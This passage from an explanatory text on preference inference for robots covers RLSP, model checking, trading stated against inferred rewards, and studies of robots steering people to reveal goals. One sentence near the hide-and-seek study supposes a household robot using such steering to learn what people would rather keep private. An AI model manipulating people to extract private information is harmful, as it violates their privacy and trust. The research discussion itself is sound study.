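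With a saw, the harm from a mistake could be far greater than 10. If it were 1,000, the robot would need to be 99.9% sure before acting without asking. Looking around the workshop may never make it that sure, because even a small chance that the scene was staged limits how sure it can be. While it waits for an answer, it can unplug the saw, which delays Alice by a few seconds whichever explanation is right.

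### When the true explanation isn't on the list

The robot's five probabilities add up to 100% even if all five explanations are wrong. Suppose the manufacturer has recalled the guard and told owners to take it off and keep the screws. A robot that hasn't considered a recall will still be 60% sure that Alice is repairing the saw.

Model checking can reveal such gaps. It measures how probable the evidence was under the model as a whole, which was 0.335 for the screws in the tray. Suppose the robot had found the screws in the freezer instead, and the chance of that was one in 10,000 if Bob took the guard off and one in a million under each of the other explanations. The robot would then be 96% sure that Bob took it off. But the model as a whole gave this discovery a probability of only about one in 48,000, which is a good reason to suspect that the true explanation is missing. Any exact arrangement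 of a workshop is improbable, so a practical check would simulate many workshops from the model and count how often they contain something equally surprising.

RLSP can do the simplest kind of model check with no extra computation, because it already calculates the probability of the observed state, $p(s_0 \mid \theta)$, which it divides by when updating the weights. If this probability is zero, no past of the assumed length $T$ leads from the start to $s_0$. Shah and colleagues often found this when RLSP had the wrong $T$.

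A Boltzmann-rational Alice takes every available action with some probability. If the model gives the observed state zero probability, then under the model's assumptions she could not have reached it, whatever she wanted. The error must be in the assumed start, past horizon or dynamics, and changing the reward weights cannot fix it.

But this check is easy to pass when RLSP isn't given the starting state, because it can use any possible one, and at least one will usually fit.

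A wrong model can also fit well because a false preference makes up for the error. The robot that didn't know about dust could explain the dusty vase by supposing that Alice liked it that way. With the even prior, it gave a dusty vase a probability of 30%, so nothing seemed wrong. If it had started by assuming that only 1% of people like dust, it would have given the same vase a probability of 1.2%, against 43% for a robot that knew about dust, which would be a useful warning that its model was wrong.

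The check works better if the robot finds some preferences implausible. A robot that thinks people might want anything will rarely be surprised, because some reward function fits any behaviour. But even with sensible priors, the robot wouldn't detect the recall, since screws in a tray are unremarkable during a repair. It would have to learn about the recall from Alice, which is another reason to ask her an open question.

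### Combining the room with the instruction

Alice has usually told the robot to do something, so it also has to combine her instruction with what it infers from the room. Shah and colleagues simply add the two rewards:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{Alice}}$ contains the weights inferred from $s_0$. As before, $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ is the stated reward, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

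The two parts will usually conflict. As with the moving boxes, the inferred reward favours keeping things as they are, but people give instructions because they want something to change. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe chores as ways we want our house to differ from how it is.

Suppose Alice asks the robot to move a table into the garden. RLSP has inferred from the room that moving the table loses 2 and breaking the vase loses 5. The stated reward is 1 for the quick route, which breaks the vase, and 0.75 for a slower route around it.

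| What the robot does | Combined reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $0$ |
| Takes the slow route | $0.75\lambda - 2$ |
| Takes the quick route and breaks the vase | $\lambda - 7$ |

If $\lambda$ is below about 2.7, the robot ignores Alice and leaves the table where it is. If $\lambda$ is above 20, it breaks the vase. Between those values, it takes the slow route, as it should. But if Alice had walked past the vase less often, the inferred loss for breaking it might be only 0.5. The robot would then switch from doing nothing to breaking the vase as $\lambda$ rose past 2.5, so no value would make it take the slow route.

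Shah and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for RLSP and for the methods they compared it with. That makes the comparison fairer, but the results don't show how hard it would be to choose $\lambda$ in advance. In a gridworld, researchers can try several values and see which earns the most true reward. In Alice's house, the robot has no true reward to check against, and if it had one, it wouldn't need to infer anything. The reported successes therefore show what RLSP can do with a well-chosen $\lambda$.

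The battery world shows that the choice can matter. When the stated reward included keeping the train running, the two methods that penalise side effects succeeded only if the penalty had a small weight. The apple test avoided this problem because its stated reward was zero, so there was nothing to trade off against the penalty.

The researchers also tried using the instruction as a prior, starting RLSP with a Gaussian centred on $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ instead of adding the two rewards at the end. This assumes that the wishes behind the present room resemble the instruction, but Alice is probably giving the instruction to change the room, so the method is less principled than it looks. They compared the two methods over a range of trade-offs and found little difference, with some evidence that addition was slightly more robust.

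They also suggest that the robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her. The slower, sampling variant of RLSP could help it choose its questions by showing which weights are still uncertain and which are certain but conflict with the instruction. The robot may need to limit its questions about the second kind. If Alice has just asked it to move the table, she won't want it to ask whether she likes the table where it is. A question about the vase would be more useful.

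### The room as a first guess

Shah (2020), in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, his dissertation, calls the preference for leaving everything alone a "status quo bias". His remedy is to treat what the robot infers from the room as a starting point. The robot tries to maximise a reward function that only Alice knows. The state gives it a prior over that function, and it updates the prior as it interacts with her. In symbols, with $h$ for everything that she does and says after the robot arrives:

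$$p(\theta \mid s_0, h) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\; p(s_0 \mid \theta)\; p(h \mid \theta, s_0)$$

Alice's table shows how this differs from adding rewards. Suppose the room leaves the robot 90% sure that Alice likes the table where it is and 87% sure that she is careful about the vase. Suppose also that the chance of her asking the robot to move the table today is one in 1,000 if she likes it there and one in five if she doesn't. After her request, the robot is 96% sure that she wants the table moved, but it is still 87% sure that she is careful about the vase, because her request contains no information about that. The request overrides what the robot inferred from the room only for the table, whereas raising $\lambda$ gives the whole instruction more weight against everything inferred from the room.

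In this approach, asking a question is one of the actions the robot can choose, so it doesn't need a separate rule for when to ask. It asks when the answer is likely to improve its later choices enough to outweigh the interruption. The state doesn't have to provide everything the robot needs to know. Lindner and colleagues hope that information from the state will greatly reduce the amount of human supervision needed.

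Later interaction can correct a poor first guess, but the robot still has to interpret that interaction. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* points out that the designer of such a system has to assume some connection between rewards and behaviour, with the reward fixed for a whole episode. The system then can't represent someone who doesn't want heroin at the start of an episode but wants it later. If Alice changes her mind about the table, the robot will look for one set of wishes that explains both requests.

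The robot's own choices also affect what it can learn. If it is sure that Alice likes her saw without a guard, it will never offer to refit one, so it will never see her accept.

### A snapshot or a recording?

A robot could learn about Alice from recordings of what she does instead of from the state she left behind. In a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a reader asked Shah to compare RLSP with a system that records many people for months or years and runs IRL on the recordings. Shah expected the recordings to give better results over the same period because they contain far more data. The reader suggested that extending RLSP's past horizon might take fewer resources than recording people for longer.

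Shah still thought the recordings would probably do significantly better. He considered RLSP much more fragile, because slight errors in the dynamics, features or available actions would cause big errors in the inferred reward. He thought RLSP's bias towards the status quo might make its reward safer to maximise, but he expected both methods to work badly.

Shah said these were guesses, but there are good reasons to agree about the data. The final state is only one moment of a complete recording, so with a correct model of Alice, the recording is at least as informative on average. A recording of Alice unscrewing the guard, with a new blade on the bench beside her, would almost settle the question of the saw. The robot could also see her swerve to avoid the vase, which the room alone can't show.

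But a recording covers only the time when the camera was on. If Alice passes the vase five times in a recorded week without breaking it or visibly avoiding it, the odds that she is careful are only 1.6 to 1. The vase may have survived 50 passes in total, and if the robot knew that number, the odds would be 117 to 1. Alice may also object to a camera in her workshop, while the robot can already see the state of the room.

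### Getting people to reveal their goals

A robot that works alongside Alice can also influence which evidence it gets. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, have robots steer people towards "critical decision points", where different goals would lead a person to take different next actions. For example, someone who adds kale to a pan is probably making stew, while someone who adds it to a bowl is probably making salad. The researchers score each state by how much the predictions disagree:

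$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_j(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Here $\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)$ gives the probability of each next action for a person with goal $i$, and $D$ measures the difference between two such predictions. A high score means the person's next action is likely to reveal the goal. In the cooking task, the predictions also depend on everything the person has done so far.

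The robot looks a few moves ahead and weighs gaining information against making progress on the meal. It tends to do the jobs that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon or water, which leaves the person to do the steps that distinguish one recipe from another.

The researchers tested this in simulation with 30 recipes that took an average of 18.7 steps. The robot and a simulated person took turns, and only the person knew the recipe. The robot's wrong guesses added steps.

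| How the robot chose its actions | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| Steered towards decision points, using the full history | 0.70 |
| Chose actions to gain the most information | 7.02 |
| Steered towards decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Helped with the goal it currently thought most likely | 11.0 |

The robot in the first row usually stopped making wrong guesses about halfway through the meal. The robot in the second row often took specific actions that didn't fit the recipe, such as fetching an onion for a smoothie in one trial on a physical robot.

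These results depend on favourable assumptions. The simulated people never made mistakes or changed their goals, and the robot had a list of possible goals and the ways of reaching each one. In the two trials with a physical cooking robot, one of the researchers played the person. The robot also worked out goals from actions as they happened, not from a state that somebody had left behind.

In Alice's workshop, the robot could find the guard and put it beside the saw before her next cut. Whether she fits it or pushes it aside would probably show whether she prefers to work without it. But she might fit the guard only because the robot put it in front of her, so the robot would have to allow for its own influence when interpreting her choice. This test would also leave her to decide about the guard just before using the saw. Asking her would be safer and would probably reveal more.

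Ghose and colleagues also tested the method in a game of hide-and-seek, where the robot had to work out the plan of a hider trying to get away. The robot caught the hider sooner with this method than with two simpler strategies. A household robot could presumably use the same method to find out things people would rather keep to themselves.

### How well can current models name a preference?

The saw calculation assumes that the robot can recognise the relevant preference. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in simulated homes and other buildings, and the revised paper includes models from 2026. Each model received three demonstrations of someone's behaviour and a vague instruction in a new scene, such as "Prepare an apple", and had to name the unstated preference that applied. The preferences concerned where things go, how to handle them, or the order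 of tasks. Vision-language models received videos, while text-only tests used written descriptions of the scenes and actions.

| Model and evidence | Placement and handling | Order of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with videos | 63% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without demonstrations | 32% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5, with written records | 92% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5, without demonstrations | 82% | 19% |

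Gemini mostly had trouble working out the preference. When it was given the correct placement or handling preference, its plans needed an average of 0.16 changes to match the right sequence of actions. They needed 4.28 changes when it had to name the preference first, and 8.72 when it planned directly from the videos. So a robot may do better if it states the preference before acting, which would also give Alice a chance to correct it.

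GPT-5.5 scored 92% with demonstrations and 82% without them, so seeing them added only 10 points. General knowledge is often enough because many people keep similar things in similar places. It is less useful for learning how Alice differs from other people, so a robot needs evidence from her home to learn that.

If these scores applied to the saw, with a penalty of 10 for a wrong response and 1 for a question, a robot that always trusted Gemini's answer would have an expected penalty of 3.7 for placement and handling and 4.8 for the order of tasks. It would do better to ask every time. With GPT-5.5's score on placement and handling, the expected penalty would be 0.75, so on average the robot would do slightly better not to ask. Ideally, it would ask only when it was unsure. To do that it needs reliable probabilities, but the test scored only whether the model named the right preference.

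These results don't show how well the models would infer preferences from a state alone. The demonstrations recorded actions in order, and the final state often doesn't preserve that order. A bowl of chopped fruit looks much the same whether the person washed the fruit before or after cutting it. A shelf preserves where someone put things, so preferences about placement should be easier to infer from a state. Also, every demonstration in the test came from someone who was following the preferences the model had to find. To test the reasoning in Alice's workshop, researchers would need to show models a bare saw and a tray of screws, sometimes left by Alice and sometimes by Bob or the salesman, and score whether the models asked when they should have.
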